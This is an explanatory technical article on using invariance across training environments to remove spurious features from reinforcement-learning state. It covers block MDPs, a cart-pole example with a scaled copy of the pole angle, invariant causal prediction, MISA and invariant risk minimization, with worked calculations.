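# Invariance across environments for removing spurious features from reinforcement-learning state

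## Several environments that share one hidden state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It seldom has direct access to the facts that matter for its task. Instead, it receives camera images or sensor readings that also contain irrelevant details, such as the background colour, the lighting, or a second sensor's copy of the first sensor's reading. If one of these details is correlated with reward during training, the agent may learn to depend on it and then fail wherever the correlation is absent. One family of methods tries to prevent this by training the agent in several settings that share the same underlying task but differ in the irrelevant details, and keeping only the information that predicts outcomes in the same way in all of them.

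The same problem arises in ordinary prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier can therefore score well by labelling green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. That difference is evidence that the link between grass and cows depends on where the pictures were taken, and shuffling the two collections together discards it.

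### States, observations and the block MDP

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to predict what comes next; the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

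$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

where $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reward is what the agent gets now, and return is what it gets from now on. Some variables matter for the second and not for the first.

In many applications, the observations are complicated but the underlying dynamics are simple (Amortila, Foster et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*). A robot's camera produces millions of pixel values, while a handful of positions and speeds may determine what happens next. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) introduced the name "block MDP" for this setting. A block MDP has a finite set of latent states, which the agent never sees, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ between them. An emission function $q(x \mid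 s)$ turns each latent state into an observation $x$, possibly at random.

The defining assumption is that each observation comes from exactly one latent state. Many different images may show the same state, but no image can show two. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, and there exists a perfect decoder $f^*$ that maps every observation back to its state. Du and colleagues use the decoder to show that the observations themselves form an MDP. Let $s$ be the state that the decoder assigns to the current observation, and $s'$ the state that it assigns to a possible next observation $x'$. After action $a$, the agent sees $x'$ with probability

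$$p(s' \mid s,a)\; q(x' \mid s')$$

The first factor is the chance that the latent state moves from $s$ to $s'$, and the second is the chance that $s'$ then produces $x'$. Without the assumption, the problem is only partially observable, and the agent may need memory. For example, a single photograph of a swinging pole shows the pole's angle but not its speed, so it is compatible with many states. A common remedy is to give the agent the last few frames together. Du and colleagues concede that their assumption looks severe, but argue that it is necessary for efficient learning when reward may depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

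*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several environments. An environment here is one labelled setting in which the agent gathers data, such as one room with one kind of lighting. All environments share the latent states, actions, transition probabilities and reward, but each environment $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$. An observation that can occur in two environments must come from the same latent state in both. Otherwise, no single encoder (the learned function that maps observations to the agent's representation) could be right in both. The problem can still be arbitrarily hard if the environments have no observations in common, so Zhang and colleagues concentrate on emission functions that overlap in some structured way, for instance by appending extra numbers to the true state.

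### A cart-pole with a misleading extra reading

The cart-pole is a standard test problem. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The latent state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

We now add a fifth number to the observation, a copy of the angle multiplied by a factor $k$. The factor is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second, and 3 in the test environment. This set-up is adapted from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues appended a multiple of one state variable. The copy affects neither the reward nor the pole's motion, so it is a nuisance feature. A nuisance feature that correlates with good actions in the training data, as this one does, is a spurious feature.

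Suppose first that a policy has trained only where $k=1$ and has learned to read the copy. When the pole leans by 5 degrees, the copy shows 5 and the policy pushes just hard enough. In the test environment, the copy shows 15 for the same lean. The policy pushes as if the pole had nearly fallen, so the cart moves too far and the pole falls the other way.

Training on both environments reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, at least when the angle sensor is noisy. Suppose the agent estimates the angle as $\alpha z + \beta c$, where $z$ is the noisy reading and $c$ is the copy, and chooses the weights by least squares on equal amounts of data from $k=1$ and $k=2$. If the noise has a tenth of the angle's variance, the best weights are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. For a true lean of 5 degrees, the average estimate is 4 degrees in the first environment, 5.5 in the second and 7 in the test.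 The mean squared error is 5% of the angle's variance over the two training environments and 18.5% in the test environment, while the best estimate that ignores the copy has an error of 9% in both cases. Using the copy therefore lowers the only error the agent can measure during training, but doubles the error in testing.

This result depends on the noise, because with a perfect sensor the same calculation gives the copy no weight. The noise also means the example is not quite a block MDP, since a reading of 7 degrees beside a copy of 10 could come from a lean of 10 degrees with $k=1$ or a lean of 5 with $k=2$. The definitions that follow use the noiseless version.

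### Which observations the agent may treat alike

An agent that ignores the copy treats many different observations as one. To say when that is safe, let $\phi$ be a function that assigns each observation to a group. It is a model-irrelevance abstraction if, whenever $\phi(x_1)=\phi(x_2)$, the following two equations hold for every action $a$ and every group $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x_1,a] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_2,a]$$

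$$P(G \mid x_1,a) = P(G \mid x_2,a)$$

Here $P(G \mid x,a)$ is the probability that the next observation is in $G$. Observations in the same group must have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group, but they can differ in how that probability is divided among the observations within a group.

This coincides with an older notion called bisimulation, an equivalence relation between states that satisfies the same two conditions. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the name comes from the idea that two such processes can simulate each other, so whatever an agent can do in one it can also do in the other. Some older definitions require the whole reward distribution to match, but *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) explains that equal expected reward is enough to preserve the optimal values.

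An agent can then plan with the groups alone. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, state that the best policy for the groups is also optimal in the full problem. Coarser groupings can lose this property. If states are grouped only by their best action, planning on the groups can produce a policy that is not optimal in the full problem.

In the cart-pole, the function that drops the copy and keeps the other four numbers passes the test. Two observations that differ only in the copy earn the same reward, and the pole moves identically from both. Their next copies will also differ, but $P(G \mid x,a)$ sums over all values of the copy, so the factor disappears from the comparison.

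A function that drops the angle and keeps the copy also satisfies the definition in the first environment alone, because there the copy equals the angle. It fails once the second environment is added, because a copy of 10 then groups a lean of 10 degrees with a lean of 5 degrees, and these lead to different futures. Even with both environments, the agent can still keep the copy alongside the angle. A function that keeps all five numbers satisfies the definition trivially because it never groups different observations together, so a method for removing the copy must also look for a small representation.

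### Parents, ancestors and interventions

Causal graphs offer a way to find the right variables without comparing observations pair by pair. Strip the cart-pole down to three variables: the angular velocity $\omega$, the angle $\theta$ and the copy $c$. Ignore the cart and gravity, and let the copy arrive one step late, so that causes act only from one step to the next. The equations are

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + a_t + \text{noise}$$

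$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t + \text{noise}$$

$$c_{t+1} = k\,\theta_t$$

and the reward at time $t$ depends only on $\theta_t$. As a graph, this is a chain from $\omega$ to $\theta$ to the reward, with a side branch from $\theta$ to $c$.

The parents of a variable are its direct causes, which appear on the right-hand side of its equation. Its ancestors are all its causes, direct and indirect. Leaving aside the agent's action, the reward has one parent, $\theta$, and two ancestors, $\theta$ and $\omega$. The copy is an effect of the angle and is neither a parent nor an ancestor of the reward.

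An agent that kept only the reward's parent could not distinguish a motionless upright pole from one swinging through the upright position at speed. Both earn the same reward at that moment, but their rewards differ a second later. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ancestors of the reward give a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment. The proof uses the fact that every parent of an ancestor is itself an ancestor, so the next values of this set depend only on its current values, the action and noise. In the full cart-pole, they say, position and angle are enough to predict reward, but predicting return also requires the two velocities.

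An intervention changes the mechanism that generates one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 is an intervention on the copy, because it changes the third equation but not the first two. A fault that freezes the copy at zero is also an intervention on the copy. A heavier pole would be an intervention on $\omega$, and the environments would no longer share their latent dynamics. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that environments differ only by interventions on variables that are not ancestors of the reward. This strong condition allows new paint, new camera angles and miscalibrated spare sensors, but not worn joints or slippery floors.

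### Three things that may stay constant

"Invariant" has several meanings in this literature, and methods that share the word can disagree about which features to keep. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues brings the meanings apart. A variable $X_1$ causes a target $Y$, which causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \quad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \quad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

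Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is a normal random variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The task is to predict $Y$, and a predictor meant to work in new environments should use $X_1$ and ignore $X_2$.

One possible requirement is that the features have the same distribution in every environment, so that the environment cannot be identified from them. $X_1$ fails this requirement because its variance doubles. Every weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ also fails, unless both weights are zero. Even where suitable features exist, *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that matched features and low training error do not ensure low error in a new setting. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the agent's behaviour affects what it observes. If the agent balances the pole well in one environment and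 badly in the other, the distributions of the true angle differ, so requiring them to match favours discarding the angle.

A different requirement is that the distribution of the target given the features must be the same in every environment, though the distribution of the features themselves may vary. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is based on this requirement. It tests whether each set of predictors gives equal predictions across environments, then keeps the predictors common to all the sets that pass. $X_1$ fails this requirement too, because the spread of $Y$ around its average for a given $X_1$ grows with $\sigma^2$, even though the average stays the same. According to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), the choice between this requirement and matched features should follow from the causal structure of the problem.

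The weakest condition on the target is that the best predictor from the features is the same in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average of $Y$ given the features is the same in every environment. $X_1$ satisfies this condition, with the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$. $X_2$ alone does not, because its best regression coefficient changes from 0.952 to 0.976 between environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this condition in a training objective that seeks features on which one predictor is optimal in every environment. An empty set of features also satisfies the condition, since the average of $Y$ is always zero, so the condition is useful only when the predictor must also be accurate.

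If the distribution of the target given the features is the same in every environment, then so is the best predictor of the target from those features. The features themselves can have the same distribution in every environment without either of these being true. Applied across environments, the model-irrelevance abstraction requires that, given the current group, the average reward and the full distribution of the next group both stay constant. It therefore places the weaker requirement on the reward and the stronger one on the next group.

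### Positions and disputes

The cart-pole agent could discard the copied angle, because its relation to the true angle changes between environments. ICP and IRM are used to discard such features, as are the two methods of Zhang and colleagues, known as MISA, which learn a model-irrelevance abstraction from several environments.

Defenders of pooled training, which combines the data from all environments and ignores where each sample came from, reply that special methods are unnecessary. They argue that if the data are varied enough and the true state is recoverable, any reliance on the copy will reduce accuracy on some of the data, so ordinary training will remove that reliance.

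The opposite objection is that the copy is worth keeping, because it is free of noise and the unscaled sensor may not be. An agent that compares the two over a few steps can work out that the factor is now about 3, divide the copy by it, and measure the angle more accurately than any agent that discarded the copy.

These positions still disagree on three points. The first is how many environments the agent needs. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models in which the number of environments grows with the size of the representation, but they found two were enough in many of their problems. The second is whether invariance can distinguish causes from correlates, since a correlated feature can predict in the same way in every training environment if none of them disturbs the correlation. The third is what experiments with agents show, because much of the theory concerns prediction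 from data already collected by someone else, while a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own.

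## Testing which state variables predict the same in every environment

The theory of invariance is strongest when the observation already consists of separate, named variables, like the five numbers of the cart-pole. The agent then only has to choose which variables to keep. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) makes this choice while limiting the probability of keeping a wrong one. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed ICP in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* to find the direct causes of a target such as a gene's activity, but the target can also be an agent's reward.

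### The assumption and the test

Let $Y$ be the target and $X_1,\dots,X_p$ the candidate predictors, with data from several environments. Peters and colleagues assume that some set $S^*$ of the predictors satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{j \in S^*} \beta_j X_j^e + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$. The intercept $\mu$ and the coefficients $\beta_j$ are the same everywhere. So is the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$, which must be independent of the predictors in $S^*$. The predictors themselves may have any distribution, and it may change from one environment to the next.

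Causal graphs give a reason to expect such a set. Suppose linear equations generate all the variables, no hidden variable affects the target, and no environment intervenes on the target itself. Then the target's parents satisfy the assumption. Intervening on a parent changes its values, but the target still depends on those values through the same equation. Nobody needs to know which variables the environments have changed, or how. An agent's sensors, starting positions and behaviour may therefore differ between environments, as long as the rule that turns states and actions into reward stays the same.

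Since $S^*$ is unknown, ICP tests every subset $S$ of the predictors, including the empty one. The hypothesis for each subset is that a regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments. ICP discards the subsets for which a test rejects this hypothesis at level $\alpha$, often 0.05, and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share:

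$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S$$

If the test rejects every subset, ICP returns the empty set.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first leaves out each environment in turn and fits the regression to the data from all the others. It then uses a Chow test, a standard check of whether two samples share one regression, to see whether the errors in the left-out environment are larger than expected by chance. The second fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. It is faster and easier to extend to nonlinear models, but it does not account for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

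### A worked example with one cause and one nuisance

Let the reward be $R = x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is a state variable and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. The agent also observes a nuisance feature $n = cx + \nu$, where $\nu$ is noise with variance 0.01. In environment 1, $c=1$ and $x$ has variance 1. In environment 2, $c=2$ and $x$ has variance 4, because the starting states are more spread out. All means are zero.

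There are four subsets to test. For the subset $\{n\}$, the regression slope is the covariance of $R$ and $n$ divided by the variance of $n$:

$$\frac{c\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 0.01}$$

This is $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$ in environment 1 and $8/16.01 \approx 0.50$ in environment 2. The same kind of calculation gives the other entries:

| Predictors | Slope, environment 1 | Slope, environment 2 | Error variance, environment 1 | Error variance, environment 2 | Result |
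|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 | fails |
| $n$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.010 | 1.002 | fails |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| $x$ and $n$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | passes |

The subsets $\{x\}$ and $\{x,n\}$ pass, and their intersection is $\{x\}$, so ICP drops the nuisance $n$. The error variances for $\{n\}$ are almost equal, so within either environment $n$ looks nearly as good a predictor as $x$. The subset $\{n\}$ fails only because its slope changes between environments. The true cause $x$ passes even though its variance is four times as large in the second environment.

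These values are exact, but with finite data ICP has to detect the differences through noise. Suppose the agent has 100 samples from each environment. The two slopes on $n$ differ by 0.49, nearly five standard errors, so comparing them directly would almost always reject $\{n\}$. The Chow test would miss the difference more often than not, because it spreads the effect of one changed slope over the noise in 100 errors. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, prove that the Chow test is slower than necessary at detecting changed coefficients, and they replace it with separate tests for the coefficients and the error variance. If a test wrongly accepts $\{n\}$ alongside $\{x\}$, ICP returns the empty set because the two sets have no variable in common.

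### Why the output rarely contains a false cause

ICP may run thousands of tests, and one would expect some of them to go wrong. The guarantee survives because only one of them has to go right. If the test doesn't reject the true set $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$. A test at level $\alpha$ rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. Therefore

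$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(S^* \text{ not rejected}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The proof needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, because accepting wrong subsets can only shrink the intersection. It also does not require the environments to differ in any particular way. With a single environment, or several identical ones, the empty set satisfies the hypothesis and ICP normally returns nothing, which is uninformative but not false. Peters and colleagues also combine the confidence intervals from all the accepted subsets into intervals for the coefficients, which cover the true values with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

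The guarantee held in simulations. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets from each of 100 kinds of random linear system and ran ICP with $\alpha=0.05$. ICP kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while the rate for each of the other methods they tried, including ordinary regression, reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of causes. It was the best method in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

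The comparison with regression somewhat overstates ICP's advantage when the target is a reward. Regression goes wrong in such simulations largely because some of the candidate predictors are effects of the target, and effects often predict it very well. An agent's observation at time $t$ normally comes before the reward at time $t$, so it can't be an effect of that reward. In the worked example, an ordinary regression on $x$ and $n$ with pooled data would also give $n$ a weight of zero given enough samples, because the agent measures $x$ exactly.

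Peters and colleagues assume independent samples within each environment, but an agent's successive observations depend on each other. Pfister and colleagues show that a version of the guarantee holds even when the predictors are dependent over time and change in any pattern, as long as the noise in the target is independent from one step to the next and has the same normal distribution at every step. A reward with fresh measurement noise at each step fits this condition well. Their method also doesn't need environment labels, because it looks for changes over time.

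### Why the agent needs the reward's ancestors

ICP applied to the reward finds at best the reward's parents. In the simplified cart-pole, the only parent is the angle $\theta$, which is the same for an upright pole at rest and a pole swinging through upright. Grouping these two states violates the second condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction, because their next angles have different distributions, so the agent also needs the angular velocity $\omega$.

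Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues assumes a block MDP in which the latent state consists of some of the observed variables. It also assumes that the variables at time $t$ can affect only the reward at time $t$ and the variables at time $t+1$, and that the next values of different variables are independent given the current observation. Each environment intervenes on one variable that is not an ancestor of the reward. Let $S$ be the set of variables in the reward function and all their ancestors in the transition graph, and let $[x]_S$ be the part of the observation $x$ that belongs to $S$. The theorem states that keeping only the variables in $S$, with $\phi(x) = [x]_S$, gives a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment.

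The condition on reward holds because $S$ includes everything in the reward function, so two observations that agree on $S$ have the same expected reward. For the condition on transitions, Zhang and colleagues split the transition probability in environment $e$ into two factors. With the action written out, the split is

$$P_e(x' \mid x,a) = f\big([x']_S \mid [x]_S, a\big)\; g_e\big([x']_{\bar S} \mid x,a\big)$$

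The first factor depends on the current observation only through $[x]_S$ because the parents of every variable in $S$ are also in $S$. It has no subscript $e$ because no environment intervenes on these variables. The second factor sums to 1 over the next values of the other variables, which removes everything that differs between environments. The remaining factor is the same for any two observations that agree on $S$.

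This argument does not require linear equations or a particular number of environments. The theorem assumes the causal graph is known and shows that the ancestors in it are sufficient. ICP addresses the separate problem of finding those ancestors from data.

### Linear MISA, step by step

The simpler of the two MISA methods uses ICP repeatedly to trace the causes of the reward backwards. Its data are stored transitions, each with a label for the environment it came from. For $n$ observed variables, it works as follows:

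1. Start with an empty set $S$ and a stack that contains only the reward. A stack is a list from which one always takes the most recent entry.
2. Take the top entry off the stack and run ICP with this entry as the target, at level $\alpha/n$. The predictors are the current variables. If the target is itself a state variable, ICP predicts its next value.
3. Add the variables that ICP returns to $S$, and put those that have not yet been targets on the stack.
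4. Repeat from step 2 until the stack is empty, then keep the variables in $S$ and drop the others.

Step 3 differs slightly from the pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues, which adds new variables to $S$ before putting them on the stack and then skips any stack entry already in $S$. Followed literally, the pseudocode would stop after finding the reward's parents. Step 3 keeps a separate record of past targets to produce the behaviour their text describes.

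In the simplified cart-pole, suppose for now that the reward is linear in the angle and that every call to ICP finds all the parents. The first call targets the reward and returns $\theta$. The second targets the next angle and returns $\theta$ and $\omega$, of which only $\omega$ is new. The third targets the next angular velocity and returns $\omega$, since the only other cause is the agent's push. The stack is now empty and $S = \{\theta,\omega\}$. The copy never enters $S$, although it is closely correlated with the angle.

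ICP needs environments in which the distribution of the pole's motion differs. If only the copy's factor $k$ changed and the agent behaved the same everywhere, that distribution would be the same in all environments, so the empty set would pass every test and ICP would return nothing. Changing the equation for the angle or the velocity would make the distribution differ, but it would also break Theorem 1's condition that environments leave the reward's ancestors alone. Different starting states avoid both problems because they change how widely the angle and velocity vary without changing the equations.

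That condition also keeps mistakes from spreading. Pfister and colleagues warn that ICP can't take every variable in a system as its target, because the environments must not intervene on the target. Linear MISA meets this requirement as long as it has made no mistake, since its targets are then only the reward and the reward's ancestors. If a nuisance feature is wrongly added to $S$ and becomes a target, its equation differs between environments, so ICP should reject every subset and return nothing. The feature then stays in $S$ but doesn't bring in other variables.

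Dividing $\alpha$ by $n$ keeps the probability of including any false variable at or below $\alpha$. A false variable can enter only if ICP errs on one of the correct targets, which are the reward and its ancestors. If at least one of the $n$ variables is a nuisance, there are at most $n-1$ ancestors, so there are at most $n$ correct targets. Each call errs with probability at most $\alpha/n$, and these probabilities sum to at most $\alpha$. In the full cart-pole with its copied angle, $n$ is 5, so an overall level of 0.05 means testing at 0.01 in each call.

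This protects the agent from keeping a nuisance feature, but not from omitting a cause. If the second call in the cart-pole example returned only $\theta$, the algorithm would stop with $S=\{\theta\}$, which contains only ancestors but not enough information to balance a moving pole. An incomplete list of causes may satisfy a scientist who wants no false discoveries, but an agent may do worse with an incomplete state than with a complete state plus one nuisance feature. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim to recover the exact causal set only under further conditions on the training environments, which ensure that each call finds all the parents.

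Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, return more variables than ICP by taking the union of all minimally invariant sets, which pass the test but contain no smaller set that passes. They prove that, with a perfect test, this union contains only ancestors of the target and includes everything ICP would return. The union also passes the test itself, which ICP's output sometimes does not. However, the test must now be good at rejecting wrong sets as well as accepting right ones. In the worked example, if $\{n\}$ wrongly passes along with $\{x\}$ and $\{x,n\}$, ICP returns nothing, whereas invariant ancestry search returns both $x$ and $n$.

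### The cost of testing every subset

A set of $p$ variables has $2^p$ subsets. The cart-pole's five variables give 32 subsets per call. With at most five correct targets, linear MISA needs about 160 tests. Twenty variables give more than a million subsets per call, and fifty give about $10^{15}$.

Peters and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. The search can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no variable in common, which includes the case where the empty set passes, because the answer is then certain to be empty. An analyst who assumes that the target has at most $s$ causes can ignore larger subsets. The analyst can also start by selecting a few promising variables with an ordinary regression method. If this selection keeps all the causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the overall guarantee weakens only to $1-2\alpha$. In a study of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues selected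 ten candidate causes for each gene and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets per gene.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider a simplified task with two environments, linear relationships and exactly known variances and covariances. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero coefficients in both environments, so most computer scientists would believe that no method can solve every case in polynomial time. The result holds even if the data determine a single correct answer. However, it concerns the worst case, and particular systems may be much easier.

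Gu and colleagues propose a cheaper method for such systems. Instead of accepting or rejecting whole subsets, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal E} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\,|\beta_j|$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of environments. The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the pooled data. The second penalises each variable in proportion to a weight $w_j$, which is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when variable $j$ takes part in them. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary pooled regression. If the causal variables have a suitably simple structure, a large enough $\lambda$ gives the causal coefficients at an affordable cost, and values in between trade some stability for accuracy.

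### What goes wrong when the relationships are not linear

Linear MISA also assumes that the reward and the next state are linear in the current variables. The usual cart-pole reward violates this assumption because it falls when the pole leans to either side. If left and right leans are equally common, the best straight line through reward against angle is flat, so a linear test cannot identify the angle as a cause.

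Worse, a linear test on nonlinear data can select a false cause. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which $X_1$ varies between environments and

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac12 X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta_2$$

where $\eta_Y$ and $\eta_2$ are independent normal noise with equal variance. The only cause of $Y$ is $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an effect. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + \eta_Y + \eta_2$, and using this to eliminate the square from the first gives

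$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + \tfrac12(\eta_Y - \eta_2)$$

The remaining noise is independent of both predictors, because the sum and the difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent. A linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ is therefore the same in every environment. No other subset of variables passes the invariance test, so ICP returns the effect along with the cause, no matter how much data is available. The example proves that the guarantee can fail, but it is weak evidence about how often that will happen because it needs finely tuned equations.

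Heinze-Deml and colleagues replace the linear hypothesis with a general one, that the target is independent of the environment once the variables in $S$ are known. The same argument gives the guarantee, provided that the new test rejects true hypotheses no more often than its significance level allows. No useful test can ensure this for every distribution, so each of the six they compare makes some assumption about how simple the relationships are. One that did well across many simulations fits a flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether the model's errors have the same distribution in every environment. The tests often failed to find the full set of causes when there were more than two.

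They also tried the nonlinear version on real data, using continents as environments and national fertility rates as the target. They left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. The method's 80% prediction intervals contained the true change 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a random forest, a standard flexible predictor, using all the variables. This favours invariance in new environments, though a crude forecast based on the average change on the other continents reached 68%, and its 95% intervals achieved their intended coverage.

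An agent could also use nonlinear ICP, which Zhang and colleagues note can replace linear ICP in their algorithm. But nonlinear ICP can only choose among the variables it is given. If the input is a camera image, those variables are pixels, and no single pixel represents the angle of the pole.

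## Training an encoder to discard what differs between environments

An agent that sees images has to construct its own variables because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causal relations hold between the objects pictured, not between pixels. It can do this by training an encoder, usually a neural network, with an objective that penalises information whose relation to the outcome changes between environments.

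### Invariant risk minimization

IRM divides a predictor into an encoder $\Phi$ and a final predictor $w$ that works on the encoder's output. Let $R^e$ be the average prediction error in environment $e$. IRM chooses $\Phi$ and $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$$

under the constraint that, for every environment $e$ and every alternative final predictor $v$,

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi) \;\le\; R^e(v\circ\Phi)$$

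The sum is the ordinary pooled error. The constraint requires that, with the encoder fixed, no other final predictor does better than $w$ in any single environment.

A spurious feature should violate this constraint because its best weight changes between environments. In the earlier chain, $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, which causes $X_2$, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If the encoder passes on both variables, the best rule is $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ in the first environment and $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$ in the second. No single $w$ is optimal in both, so the constraint rules out this encoder. An encoder that passes on only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint with $\hat Y = X_1$.

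The loss of accuracy in training is large. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while the best rule for the pooled data, $0.0625X_1 + 0.9375X_2$, has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96. Giving up that accuracy makes sense only if $X_2$ may behave differently in later environments. The method also requires the spurious correlations to vary across the training environments while the relevant relationships stay the same, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states explicitly.

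### The gradient penalty

Checking the constraint exactly means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment every time the encoder changes, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The first penalty they consider, the distance between $w$ and the best final predictor in each environment, does not fall smoothly as the encoder stops using $X_2$. If the encoder shrinks $X_2$ to a millionth of its size, the best final predictor multiplies it by a million to compensate.

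The practical version, IRMv1, lets the encoder output the prediction itself and fixes the final predictor as multiplication by $w=1$. It then measures how fast the error would change if $w$ moved:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

For squared error, the derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(Y-\Phi)]$. It is zero when rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error.

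In the example, the pooled rule has a derivative of 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, because its predictions are slightly too large in one and slightly too small in the other. The derivatives cancel when added, so pooled training stops at this rule. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they can't cancel.

A short calculation shows which rules escape the penalty altogether. For the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, let $s = a+b$. The derivative is zero when

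$$\sigma^2\big[s(1-s) + b(1-b)\big] = b^2$$

The right-hand side is the same in both environments, but the left-hand side doubles unless the bracket is zero. So both sides must be zero, which leaves $b=0$ and $a$ equal to 0 or 1. The rule with $a=0$ always predicts zero and has twice the error of $\hat Y = X_1$, so the error term favours $\hat Y = X_1$, and two environments are enough to identify it here.

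With a finite $\lambda$, however, the best rule still uses $X_2$. At $\lambda = 1000$ it is about $0.92X_1 + 0.23X_2$. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error, which would still give $X_2$ a weight of about 0.06 in this example. The penalty is also non-convex, so training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts.

IRM imposes only the weakest condition on the target, that the same predictor be best in every environment. IRMv1 checks even less, only whether rescaling the final prediction would help. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some non-invariant predictors can pass this test, and later authors proved that the failure can be serious. EILLS, a linear method, applies a stricter check. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes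 it as penalising dependence between the prediction errors and the predictor variables.

### Changes to the penalty for flexible networks

A large network can make the penalty small without discarding anything. For squared error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$4\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi(Y-\Phi)]\big)^2 \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]\; R^e(\Phi)$$

The left-hand side is the penalty in environment $e$. If the network fits the training data almost perfectly, $R^e$ is close to zero and so is the penalty, whichever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a version of this for general smooth losses.

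Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy is to imitate environments more extreme than those in the data. They train against the worst weighted sum of the environments' penalties, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a lowest permitted weight of −1, this sum is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller. To make such sums meaningful, they square the derivative for each sample before averaging, instead of averaging first.

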